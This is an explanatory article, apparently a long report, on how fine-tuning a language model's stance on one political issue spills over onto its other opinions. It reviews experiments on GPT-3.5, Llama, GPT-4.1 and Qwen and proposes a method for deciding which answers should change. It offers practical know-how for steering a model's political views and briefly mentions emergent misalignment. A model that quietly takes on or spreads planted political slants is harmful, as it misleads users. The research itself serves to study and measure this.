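# Changing a language model's stance on one political issue without moving the others

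## Why training on one issue moves a model's other opinions

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute each prediction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, typically a few dozen to a few thousand questions, each paired with the answer the developer wants. Companies use it to give a model a house style, knowledge of a trade or a fixed position on a policy.

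For each example the training program computes a loss:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th fragment of the wanted answer, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that fragment given the question and the fragments before it. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which makes the wanted answer more probable, and then moves to the next example. The formula contains no term for questions outside the training set, but the weights that change also produce the answers to those questions.

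Researchers can study how fine-tuning changes a model's answers without settling whether the model has opinions the way a voter does. A model's stance is the side its answers take on a contested question. Researchers measure it over many questions and many samples because the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a small change of wording can swing the answer. In most of this research, a second language model places each answer on a left–right scale drawn from American politics, and the researchers average the results.

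The target issue is the political question, or narrow group of questions, on which a developer wants to change a model's stance. An off-target issue is any other question on which the model's stance is measured. Spillover is a change on off-target issues caused by training on the target issue, compared with the original model (the model before that training). Confinement means getting the intended change with no off-target changes beyond those the new stance requires.

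### One training example and what it changed

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One was what determines the optimal tax base for revenue collection. The right-leaning answer, written in dry academic prose, favours taxing consumption over capital, states that high rates on capital and high earners often reduce revenue, and recommends narrow tax bases with low rates. Many economists would defend this answer, and it doesn't mention race, sex or religion.

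When asked only what it thought about Black people, a model trained on 200 answers of this kind attributed remaining disparities between Black and white Americans mainly to acquired skills and preferences, and gave ongoing discrimination little weight. Asked a similar question about transgender people, it mentioned "social contagion" among adolescents and objected to pronoun mandates. On immigrants, it said that low-skilled immigration depresses native wages and costs the state money for decades. The researchers asked each model eight such open questions, 20 times each. A GPT-4.1 judge labelled 28 percent of the right-trained model's answers extreme, compared with none of the original model's.

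### The 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2

The finding predates GPT-4.1. Chen, He and colleagues built a data set called IDEOINST for *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), and later researchers have reused it. They started with Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write more, to reach about a thousand on each of six topics. GPT-4 then answered every question twice, once from the left and once from the right, without naming the leaning. A right-leaning answer on immigration, for instance, supports a border wall as a physical deterrent that upholds the rule of law.

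The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on up to about 1,000 answers on one topic from one political side. Before training, they removed questions that touched on any of the other five topics. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 labelled right-leaning, before and after training on right-leaning immigration answers.

| Issue | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
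|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration (target) | 31 | 89 | 48 | 89 |
| Crime and guns | 33 | 76 | 46 | 27 |
| Economy and inequality | 9 | 75 | 17 | 33 |
| Gender and sexuality | 2 | 51 | 10 | 30 |
| Race | 3 | 60 | 7 | 24 |
| Science | 5 | 30 | 38 | 18 |

Right-leaning training on immigration moved GPT-3.5's answers to the right on every other issue, and moved them further on the economy than on immigration itself. In Llama-2-7B, the same training lowered the share of right-leaning gun answers, although the diagram that opens Chen and colleagues' paper shows immigration training moving a model's gun answers to the right. The left-leaning share stayed at 52 percent, while the neutral share rose from 2 to 21 percent. On science, the neutral share rose from 23 to 59 percent. So part of the change in this model was that it took a side less often. Right-leaning training on the economy, race or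 science did raise its share of right-leaning gun answers, to between 59 and 68 percent. The immigration result is therefore an exception, but it would have affected a developer training this model on immigration.

Training Llama-2-7B on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its scores on race and the economy close to the left end of the scale. Training it on 100 right-leaning answers about gender instead moved both scores clearly to the right but barely changed its immigration score.

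To test whether the models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, the team gave them the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public quiz, and scored the answers with the quiz's own algorithm. Left-leaning training moved both models towards the quiz's libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them towards its authoritarian right, whichever topic had supplied the examples. When Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers instead, right-leaning training had shifted GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34. The direction of the shift was the same under a different test and judge, though its size depended heavily on the model.

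### Economics training on GPT-4.1

The questions in IDEOINST are openly political. Graham and colleagues examined whether training on drier material would also shift a model's opinions on other topics. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to their 200 economics questions and trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. They then tested the copies on ten categories that weren't in the training data, including criminal justice, health, education, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Scores run from 0 (fully right) to 1 (fully left).

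Both partisan models moved in the expected direction on all ten off-target categories, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The right-trained model's shifts ranged from −0.13 on cultural taste to −0.32 on criminal justice, and the left-trained model's from +0.15 to +0.23. On average, this spillover was nearly as large as the intended change on economics, and the right-trained model moved more on criminal justice than on economics. The right-trained model's average shift across the ten categories was about −0.20, compared with −0.23 on 25 economics questions held back from training. The left-trained model's was about +0.19, compared with +0.26 on the same questions.

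The control was a set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the scores barely moved. This evidence is useful but limited, because a judge rating political lean will find little in an answer about jigsaws whatever the model writes. The control mainly rules out the possibility that the judge scored a new academic tone as conservative. A test without a judge gives stronger evidence. The models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option 159 times and could reply only with a letter. The right-trained model picked the left-coded option 23 percent of the time, and the left-trained model picked it 84 percent of the time. The two models also moved in opposite directions on about 1,500 Pew survey questions, though by much less.

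The team built other training sets too, and these show how little politics the examples need to contain:

- 100 short conversations about music, in which one version prefers country and the other hip-hop. The country version moved the ten categories by about −0.22 on average, slightly more than right-leaning economics did.
- 62 answers on business and finance, covering matters like pricing and portfolio allocation, which produced roughly three-quarters of the effect of the main economics sets.
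- 50 pieces of workplace advice written in the manner of a diversity-minded HR consultant, which moved the model left by about 0.15.

The researchers repeated the work on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved its average score 0.087 to the left, and training on right-leaning ones moved it 0.039 to the right. But balanced answers moved it 0.060 to the right, so on that measure Gemma's rightward shift can't be attributed to right-leaning content. Right-leaning training did have the larger effect on the forced choices, where the right-trained Gemma picked left-coded options 18 points less often than the original, and the balanced one only 6 or 7 points less often. On GPT-4.1 the balanced model also drifted right, though by much less than the right-trained one. If a developer trains a model on economics and it becomes a little more conservative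 elsewhere, the cause may be the subject rather than the side taken.

### Sports teams and survey topics

Spillover doesn't have to follow party lines. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 99 answers naming favourite sports teams from the American South, and another copy on 98 answers naming favourites from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. To test this, he asked both copies nine political questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

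Both copies changed a lot, and in similar ways. The original model had answered 5 on support for the US immigration enforcement agency, and both copies often answered 0. Both supported the right to bear arms more than the original did, and both supported abortion. When Terry asked for reasons, the copies sometimes contradicted their own number or wrote nonsense. He offers two explanations besides a political one. The original model tends to deny having personal views, and training only on blunt preferences may have taught the copies to voice opinions at all. Alternatively, the training may have damaged the model, so that the new spread of answers is noise. Terry's test had only nine questions, each in a single wording, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The results do show that a large off-target change can occur without any coherent ideology behind it, and that such a change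 could be completely hidden in an average left–right score.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, sorted Pew survey questions into eight topics. He trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, to reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers on one topic, then tested it on each of the others. He measured the gap between the model's answers and the public's by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must move, and how far along the ordered answer options, to turn one distribution into the other. Training on almost any topic brought the model closer to the public on the rest. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID or politics, and on the culture around technology after training on technology.

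Part of this apparent transfer between related topics may come from a change in the model's overall confidence. In a related experiment, Jo flattened or sharpened all the model's answer probabilities by one common factor, which added no information about any topic, and the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Full fine-tuning reached 0.13 on unseen questions, so adjusting confidence alone achieved more than half the improvement. The distance also doesn't show whether the model's answers moved left or right.

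All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models that answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. Graham and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for reasoning models or for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards or penalises answers the model has generated. They point out that emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples such as computer code with security holes, has appeared in both settings. This gives some reason to expect political spillover there as well, but it is an inference from experiments on harmful behaviour, not on political opinions.

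### Three explanations

People's opinions on different issues are correlated. Someone who argues in print for low taxes on capital, for example, is more likely than average to dislike environmental regulation. A model trained on the writing of millions of people learns these correlations. According to the persona explanation, training the model on right-leaning economics makes it more likely to write as a person with those economic views would on every subject, because this lowers the loss more easily than learning a rule that applies only to economics.

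Graham and colleagues lean towards the persona view, mostly from reading the outputs, and leave a direct test to future work. Their music results fit it well. A taste for country music suggests a type of American, though it implies nothing about sentencing policy. A model trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment, which resembles a character more than a party platform. When the team rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in an ordinary chatbot tone, keeping the content the same, the average off-target shift fell from about 0.20 to 0.13. Terry's result counts against the persona view, because a Southern sports fan is a recognisable type and the expected conservatism did not appear. A team name alone may be too weak a cue, whereas the country-music answers also included complaints about filthy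 lyrics.

If personas are the cause, how much the model's other opinions move depends on what the training examples reveal about the speaker. Answers written in the model's usual voice should move them less. A training set in which the same speaker takes the new side on the target issue and keeps the original model's side on other issues should also move them less, because no familiar type of person fits all the examples. Adding more examples on the target issue alone would not help.

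Another explanation is that the same parts of the network help to produce answers about guns, taxes and race, so changing them for one issue changes them for all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, found neurons in four small models whose activity differed between left-trained and right-trained copies on all six IDEOINST topics. Copying that activity from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right across topics. In GPT-4.1, economics training also slightly changed how often the model chose to turn left or right at a fork in the road. This explanation fits that result better than the persona explanation does, because free-market economists have no known preference for turning either way. The political and directional meanings of "right" presumably overlap somewhere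 in the network.

Unlike the persona explanation, this one predicts that a developer can reduce spillover by protecting the shared parts of the network during training, whatever the examples look like, and that smaller changes to the weights will move other opinions less. Both explanations can be true, since any persona must have some physical basis in the network, and the neurons that Zhang and colleagues found may be that basis. To separate the two in practice, a developer could test whether rewriting the examples or restricting changes to the weights reduces spillover more.

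The remaining explanation is that the issues overlap in content. The immigration answers in IDEOINST appeal to obeying the law, and so do the answers against gun licences. Answers on race and on inequality both appeal to individual effort. Chen and colleagues filtered out questions that mentioned another topic, but that kind of filter cannot remove a shared premise. A model that has learned to give such a premise more weight will apply it wherever it is relevant. Jo's strongest pairs of topics also support this explanation.

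If shared content causes spillover, the effect should be strongest between closely related issues and fade with distance. The GPT-4.1 results show little of that pattern. Training on left-leaning economics moved cultural taste by +0.20, as much as it moved criminal justice and more than it moved the environment, even though taxes and regulation come up constantly in environmental questions. Shared content is very unlikely to be the main cause of these results, and it cannot explain the music results. Where it does cause spillover, though, it limits how much can be removed without making the model contradict itself, a limit the other two explanations do not imply. For example, a model might come to reject rent control because price ceilings cause shortages, yet still support a ceiling on bread prices with no reason for treating the two differently.

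## Deciding which other answers should change

A test that counts every off-target change as a fault would give full marks to a model that opposes rent control because it causes shortages but still supports a ceiling on bread prices. Those answers are inconsistent, because the argument about shortages also applies to bread. They would be consistent if the model's reason for opposing rent control were that tenants in cheap flats never move out, since that reason doesn't apply to bread.

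Before training, a developer has to decide which other answers should change, based on the model's reasons as well as its stance. A change to another answer is warranted if the new stance requires it by logic, by evidence or by a stated principle. Confinement allows only warranted changes to other answers, so the developer needs a list of them to tell whether training achieved it.

### Four kinds of link

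The tightest link is entailment, where one answer follows logically from another. If no crime deserves the death penalty, then terrorism doesn't deserve it, and if the state should never tax inheritances, then it shouldn't tax inheritances above $50 million. Most entailments between political answers run, like these, from a general claim to one of its instances, so they seldom reach a different issue. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), a founding essay in the study of public opinion, gives an exception. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower government revenue and a healthier budget balance.

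Two answers can also rest on the same evidence. If a model supports a higher minimum wage on the grounds that employers absorb modest rises in labour costs without cutting jobs, that is also a reason to expect less harm from the cost of compulsory sick pay. Opposing the increase on the grounds that higher labour costs reduce employment would be a reason to expect more harm. Neither argument is enough to decide the sick pay question, because sick pay also keeps infectious people at home.

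A shared principle links positions in a similar way, but through a value. Someone who defends abortion because adults may decide what happens to their own bodies has a reason to accept assisted dying. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* gives a hypothetical example from the right, a libertarian who thinks the state may tax people only for police, courts and a few public goods. This person will oppose public spending on health care, unemployment insurance and housing.

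The remaining link is mere association, where the same people tend to hold both views. In the United States, supporters of a carbon tax tend to support same-sex marriage, and opponents of gun control tend to call illegal immigration a serious problem. Joshi reports answers to nine questions of this kind that another researcher, Cullen, collected from 406 online participants. The correlation between attitudes to immigration and to gun control was −0.385. Support for a higher minimum wage had a correlation of 0.441 with the view that police unfairly target African Americans, slightly higher than the usual correlation between height and weight among male college students. A single left–right factor accounted for 44 percent of the variation in all nine answers.

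Converse distinguished between knowing that two opinions go together and knowing why. He wrote that most Americans of his day had absorbed the notion that communists are atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. A language model learns both kinds of information from text, and the loss used in stance training doesn't distinguish between them.

### Which links warrant a change

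If the new stance entails a different answer to another question, that answer has to change, or the model contradicts itself. An answer that rests on the same evidence as the new stance should also change if the training answers assert that evidence. If the training answers reject a higher minimum wage without giving a reason, a reader can't tell whether the objection concerns lost jobs, rising prices or freedom of contract, and each would bear on different questions. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with plain facts. If a model learns only that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both may be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to set the probability of each.

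Few other answers should therefore change unless the new stance comes with a reason that applies to many issues. A developer who wants to keep the number of changes small can choose reasons that apply only to the target issue, such as the one about sitting tenants.

A shared principle warrants changing another answer only if the model has stated the principle and facts connect it to the other issue. Joshi shows why the facts are needed with the Priority View, the moral theory that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds this view could still oppose higher minimum wages because they believe these price unskilled people out of work, and oppose affirmative action because they believe it harms the students it is meant to help. They could also oppose a relaxed approach to illegal immigration because they want to reserve scarce immigration places for people from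 much poorer countries than Mexico. Joshi doesn't claim that these beliefs are correct, but they are open to reasonable dispute, so the principle alone doesn't determine the three answers.

An association between two political views does not justify changing a model's answer on one when its answer on the other changes, though one argument suggests that it sometimes could. In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden imagines many people who think independently and are each somewhat more likely than not to get any political question right. With seven questions and a 60 percent chance on each, a person has about a 2.8 percent chance of getting all seven right and about a 1.9 percent chance of giving any particular set of answers with one mistake. The fully correct set is therefore the most common, and independent thinkers cluster around it, while other clusters form around opinion leaders. If politics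 worked like this, learning that one cluster was right about abortion would be some evidence that it was right about guns.

That reasoning does not justify spillover after stance training. It applies only when someone has discovered which cluster is right, but here a developer has chosen a position and written examples of it. The 200 answers on tax policy do not show that conservatives have a better record than liberals.

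Whether a change on one issue should also change answers on associated issues depends on what the model is for. Jo wanted a model that reproduces the American public's survey answers, and hoped that training on a few representative topics would improve its answers on the rest. Such a model should learn which opinions people tend to hold together. A model that answers users' questions about policy has no such reason to change its answers on abortion when its answers on taxes change.

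### A case with numbers

Take a model whose developer wants it to oppose a higher minimum wage, with training answers that rest on a general claim about labour costs. Three statements matter:

- A: anything that makes workers dearer to employ reduces employment.
- C: compulsory sick pay makes workers dearer to employ.
- B: compulsory sick pay reduces employment.

A and C together entail B. From this it follows that

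P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(C) − 1

The probability that A and C are both true equals P(A) + P(C) minus the probability that at least one of them is true. That last probability can't exceed 1, so the probability that both are true is at least P(A) + P(C) − 1. B is true whenever A and C both are, so the probability of B is also at least P(A) + P(C) − 1.

Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.8 to C and 0.4 to B. These are coherent, because the formula requires B to be at least 0.3. If training then raises A to 0.9 and C stays at 0.8, B must rise to at least 0.7.

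A developer who regards sick pay as off-target might add examples that hold B at 0.4. With A at 0.9, C can then be no higher than 0.5, because 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. The model's confidence in C, the premise that sick pay costs employers something, therefore has to fall from 0.8, though the developer never meant to change it. A test that includes B but leaves out C will miss this, and the change will seem perfectly confined to the target. If the developer also freezes C at 0.8, A can't rise above 0.6, so the model can't coherently hold the position that the training was supposed to give it.

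The formula gives a minimum for B, while a full calculation depends on how the model connects the claims. Suppose the model treats A and C as independent and gives no probability to sick pay causing job losses in any other way. Then its original probability for B is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and raising A to 0.9 raises B to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

All three statements are factual. The target stance is a claim about what the government should do, and some philosophers have denied that such claims can be true or false. If they can't be, they can't be probable either. On the view A. J. Ayer defended in 1936, "the state should require sick pay" expresses approval, much like a cheer. Joshi replies that this view has few defenders left. It has trouble explaining how moral sentences can serve as premises in an argument, and in modern versions of it, moral statements can be true or false.

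A further difficulty, specific to language models, is measuring their confidence. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer in 80 percent of samples, or by writing each time that it is 80 percent sure. Researchers don't know which, if either, reflects what the model has learned. A model that favours compulsory sick pay in 40 percent of samples might be uncertain, or it might be reproducing divisions in public opinion.

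A developer can avoid most of this trouble by using the formula only for factual premises. For claims about what should happen, a simpler rule is enough. The model shouldn't assert the premises of a valid argument while denying its conclusion. The formula gives the same rule when A and C both have probability 1, since B must then have probability 1 too.

### The argument that no stance can change alone

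The sick-pay case might suggest that confinement is a mistake from the start. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Every political stance has logical connections to other stances, through the reasons for it and the conclusions that follow from it.
2. When one of several connected claims changes, others have to change to keep the set consistent.
3. A model ought to give consistent answers.
4. So a developer can't change one stance alone without making the model inconsistent.

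The first premise is false for most pairs of political issues. Joshi calls two issues orthogonal if a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on the other, and he argues that most of his nine questions are orthogonal. The principles usually proposed to unify these positions don't connect them all. A belief in small government doesn't explain conservative support for spending on border security, and Hedden adds that a ban on abortion is an intrusion by big government. Joshi allows that a shared religious outlook may connect opposition to abortion with opposition to same-sex marriage, the pair with the strongest correlation in the survey (−0.544). But religion has little to do with minimum wages or business regulation.

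History also suggests that the views in these bundles aren't linked by logic. By the 1960s the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but Converse notes that some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left, on equally well-argued grounds. The Shakers, a celibate religious community, withdrew from the secular world much as the Amish do, yet they prized labour-saving technology and built a prototype of the washing machine.

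People can also change their minds about one issue at a time. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, gave thousands of Americans one of four libertarian newspaper opinion pieces, on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street. Each article criticised wasteful or meddling government, so readers could easily have applied its argument to the other subjects. In the largest of three samples, the articles moved opinions on their own subject by an average of 0.42 standard deviations and opinions on the other subjects by 0.004. In a sample of congressional staff, journalists and other political professionals, whose opinions were more tightly correlated to begin with, the shifts were 0.22 on the article's subject and 0.01 on the others.

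These results show what is possible in people, not what is rational. In another of Coppock and Green's experiments, a question that mentioned employers' "deeply held religious convictions" made respondents 0.44 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to let those employers refuse to hire gay people. The respondents' views on whether officials with religious objections could refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples hardly moved. Arguably, some respondents had accepted a principle and then failed to apply it to the officials.

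Still, a reader persuaded by an article keeps her other opinions. But when Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics, its answers on other subjects moved nearly as far as its economics answers. The trained model's answers looked more like those of a different survey respondent, one from the other political side.

The second premise of the argument is true, but it doesn't say which claim has to give way. Belief revision theory, which studies how a set of beliefs should change when a new one arrives, makes the choice explicit. Its standard version, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, dates from 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, and the theory uses plain acceptance instead of probabilities, so it suits claims about what governments should do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*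 (2006) sets it out, a revision first removes whatever contradicts the new belief and then adds the belief together with its consequences:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K is the original set of beliefs, p is the new belief and ¬p is its denial. The sign ∗ stands for revision, ÷ for removal and + for addition. If K doesn't contain ¬p, the rule removes nothing. So if a new stance contradicts none of the model's other answers, then under the theory, those answers should stay the same.

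In the sick-pay case, suppose the original model believes that sick pay raises labour costs and that it doesn't reduce employment. Together these beliefs imply that higher labour costs don't always reduce employment, which contradicts what the training teaches. To remove that conclusion, the model has to give up at least one of the two beliefs. In AGM, a remainder is a subset of the old beliefs that is as large as it can be without implying the conclusion. One remainder keeps the belief about costs, and another keeps the belief about employment. A selection function then picks the best remainder or remainders. If it picks both of these, the revised set keeps only what they have in common, and the model ends up undecided about both costs and employment.

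Any of these outcomes is logically possible. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how much they explain and giving up the least useful first, so that a single observation, for example, is given up before a law of nature. Converse described a similar choice among voters. When a party switches sides on an issue, a loyal supporter can change her mind about the party or about the issue, and whichever view she keeps is more central to her beliefs. A developer has to make this choice for the model by deciding whether to change the answer about employment or the answer about costs, since the model can't keep both.

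The theory also gives reason to protect unrelated beliefs. Some logicians have explored an alternative removal rule called severe withdrawal. Under that rule, if you take any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one of them can't be given up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible. A scholar who learns that her car isn't outside should be able to keep believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and if she learns that he didn't write it, she should be able to keep believing that her car is outside.

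A defender of confinement can also question the third premise, because a model may voice a position without believing it, as a barrister argues a client's case. Hase and colleagues describe a view on which a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, and only these simulated characters have beliefs. On that view, a training example doesn't show whose beliefs it is meant to change. They add that training a chatbot to be truthful and to avoid contradicting itself may give it something closer to a single worldview, but nobody knows to what extent.

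This reply weakens the demand for consistency less than it seems to. Isaac Levi, a founder of belief revision theory, interpreted a belief set as everything a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of it. A barrister takes on commitments in that sense too. If she tells the court that her client was in Leeds all day, she can't later place him in London that afternoon, whatever she privately thinks. Likewise, if a model tells users that raising the cost of labour always reduces employment, they can fairly hold it to that claim when they ask about sick pay. A model that reports an assigned position, and says so, commits itself to less.

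The argument therefore works only against a very strict version of confinement, in which no other answer may change, and not against a version that allows warranted changes. For most pairs of issues, changing the model's stance on one doesn't warrant any change on the other.

### What happens when researchers edit single facts

Model editing changes one fact in a trained model, such as the football team Lionel Messi plays for. Researchers in this field have had to decide which other facts should follow, and their tests are the closest thing to a worked template for sorting political questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the implied changes ripple effects. If Messi moves to Miami, his league and country of residence change as well. They built a benchmark of several thousand edits and wrote test questions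 for each. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, and it illustrates all six of their criteria:

- The new brother must now have Prince as a sibling, since the relation runs both ways.
- The professions of Prince's siblings must now include the brother's profession.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records must now include the brother, because Prince founded it.
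- Prince Roger Nelson must gain the same brother, because this is Prince's full name.
- Tyka Nelson must remain Prince's sister.
- Prince's mother must stay the same.

Most of these have political counterparts. A model that comes to oppose inheritance tax should also oppose it under the name "estate tax", but it should not change its view of sales tax as a result.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods that alter a model's weights, counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy on the related questions ranged from 38 to 66 percent. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the edits often failed to change facts that should have changed by a logical rule, and the three methods averaged only 27 to 39 percent on these. The edits also often disturbed other facts about the same subject that should have stayed the same. Two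 of the methods scored about ten points higher on these facts and the third slightly lower, but none exceeded 39 percent. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" gave the best results overall. On Meta's LLaMA-7B, this beat one of the weight-editing methods by 29 points on average.

These models were small by today's standards, and the edits concerned facts, not political stances, but the results do show that developers can't rely on training to work out which other answers should change. With one method on the model GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of the edits was 54 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for famous ones, which have more connections to other facts. Contested political issues are presumably more like the famous subjects.

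Hase and colleagues looked for a more exact standard. They trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences about people and places, with dependencies they had chosen. For instance, someone who studied at an architecture school was more likely to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the correct probability of each consequence of an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones. Hase and colleagues doubt that a few training steps on one sentence can produce rational revision, because such training resembles ordinary next-word prediction, and neither pretraining nor later training on human judgements requires a model to practise updating its beliefs.

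Later researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in latent space, the model's internal representation of what it has learned, and points to mismatches between that space and human understanding. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates the success of ripple effects to gradient similarity, the degree to which training on either of two facts would push the weights in the same direction.

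Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, a method that spreads an edit along chains of logical rules. It also cites an attempt by Baser and colleagues to predict ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are. Such a prediction could help a developer guess which answers will change, but it can't show which ones should, because a model may represent two claims similarly only because the same people make them.

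### Sorting the questions

Cohen and colleagues generated their test questions by applying hand-written rules to a database of facts, but still found it unclear how to determine automatically everything an edit should affect. No such database exists for political claims, so people have to decide which answers should change. They should finish before training starts so that the results can't influence their decisions.

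Definitions from the debate about orthogonal issues show which other answers should change. Joshi counts two issues as related only if a position on one commits a person to a position on the other. Hedden objects that this test is too strict. Support for publicly funded health care doesn't commit anyone to support publicly funded education, but it creates some rational pressure in that direction. He suggests calling two issues orthogonal only when there is no such pressure, or alternatively when each claim is equally probable whether or not the other is true, given the evidence about the subject itself and ignoring evidence about who believes what. He acknowledges that these two sorts of evidence may not separate cleanly. When a model's stance on one issue changes, its other answers must change where the new stance commits it to a different position, may change where the stance creates only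 rational pressure, and must otherwise stay the same.

In practice the work goes as follows:

1. Write down the new stance and every reason that the training answers will give for it.
2. List the off-target questions, including the factual premises that connect them to those reasons.
3. For each question, ask whether someone who accepted the new stance and reasons would contradict herself by keeping the original model's answer. If so, the answer must move. Where a contradiction could be removed in more than one way, choose which answer will give way and protect the others.
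4. If there is no contradiction, ask whether the new reasons make a different answer more likely to be right. If so, the answer may move. Record the direction and the largest acceptable change.
5. Put everything else under must not move, including questions whose only link to the target is that the same people hold both views.

The table applies this to a model that is to oppose any rise in the minimum wage because dearer labour always means fewer jobs.

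| Off-target question | Link to the new stance | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Should farm workers get a higher minimum wage? | Entailment | Must move, to no |
| Does compulsory sick pay reduce employment? | Entailment, given that sick pay raises labour costs | Must move, to 0.7 or higher |
| Does compulsory sick pay raise labour costs? | Connecting premise | Must not move |
| Should the state require sick pay? | Shared evidence | May move, towards no |
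| Should the state top up low wages out of taxes? | Shared evidence | May move, either way |
| Should gun laws be stricter? | Association | Must not move |
| Is abortion wrong in most cases? | Association | Must not move |

Answers about wage top-ups could shift in either direction. Someone who thinks minimum wages destroy jobs may see top-ups as the better way to help the low-paid, or may worry about the taxes that pay for them.

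The sorters will disagree about some questions. Hase and colleagues warn that people's judgements of how strongly one fact supports another can fall into two camps, so that an average or a majority vote represents neither. It is safer to have people from the left and the right sort the list independently, and to put a question under "may move" when they split over whether the new reasons bear on it. But if too many questions end up there, almost any result will pass, so the sorters should have to name the evidence or principle that connects each of these questions to the target. If they can't, the question belongs under "must not move".

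Developers can check the sorting for bias by reversing the target stance. If the model were instead trained to support a higher minimum wage because employers can absorb the cost, the question about requiring sick pay should still be under "may move", though any change would now be towards yes, and gun laws should still be under "must not move". Someone who calls a change warranted in one direction and spillover in the other is probably relying on which opinions usually go together. Once the list is fixed, the developer can score the trained model against it, scoring each group of questions separately.

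## Measuring the intended change and the spillover

After sorting the off-target questions, a developer needs a way to measure how far the trained model's answers have moved. The developer should do the sorting and choose the test questions, scoring method and largest acceptable change before training.

### What to prepare before training

The developer should record the original model's answers before training, since every later comparison depends on them, and use the same prompts, sampling settings and judge before and after. If the model is commercial, it may not be possible to collect these answers later, because the provider could withdraw that version. Graham and colleagues note that their GPT-4.1 results depend on OpenAI keeping one dated version of the model available.

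Some target questions should stay out of the training data. A model can memorize 200 answers, so only new questions can test whether its stance has changed. The original model scored 0.54 on Graham and colleagues' held-out economics questions, near the middle of their 0-to-1 scale.

The off-target questions should vary in how closely they relate to the target issue. For a model trained on the minimum wage, trade unions are closely related, gun laws less so, and holidays and food least of all. Graham and colleagues tested eight such everyday categories alongside ten ideological ones. They acknowledge that a hand-picked list can't reveal shifts on subjects left off it.

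A non-political control shows whether training has changed the answers in some general way that is being scored as political. The control has to suit the scale used for scoring. Scores on Graham and colleagues' hobby questions barely moved when the judge rated political lean, but they dropped by 0.27 on average when the team trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety answers and had the judge rate credulity. A control is also better if its answers could easily have moved. In the test of literal directions, right-leaning economics training raised the share of "starboard" choices over "port" from 47 to 58 percent, while the control, a choice between east and west, stayed at 50 percent.

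Training a control model on the same number of balanced answers also helps separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the stance. On criminal justice, the copy of GPT-4.1 trained on balanced answers moved 0.11 to the right, about a third as far as the copy trained on right-leaning answers.

Finally, each question needs several samples and several wordings. Graham and colleagues averaged five answers to each question and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times. They resampled questions instead of single answers because five answers to one question are weak evidence of how the model would answer a different one. Even so, their tables list the right-trained model's shift on the environment as −0.32, −0.25 and −0.22, apparently from separate runs.

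### Three ways to express a shift

Graham and colleagues calculate a signed shift for each question q:

Δ(q) = s̄(q, trained model) − s̄(q, original model)

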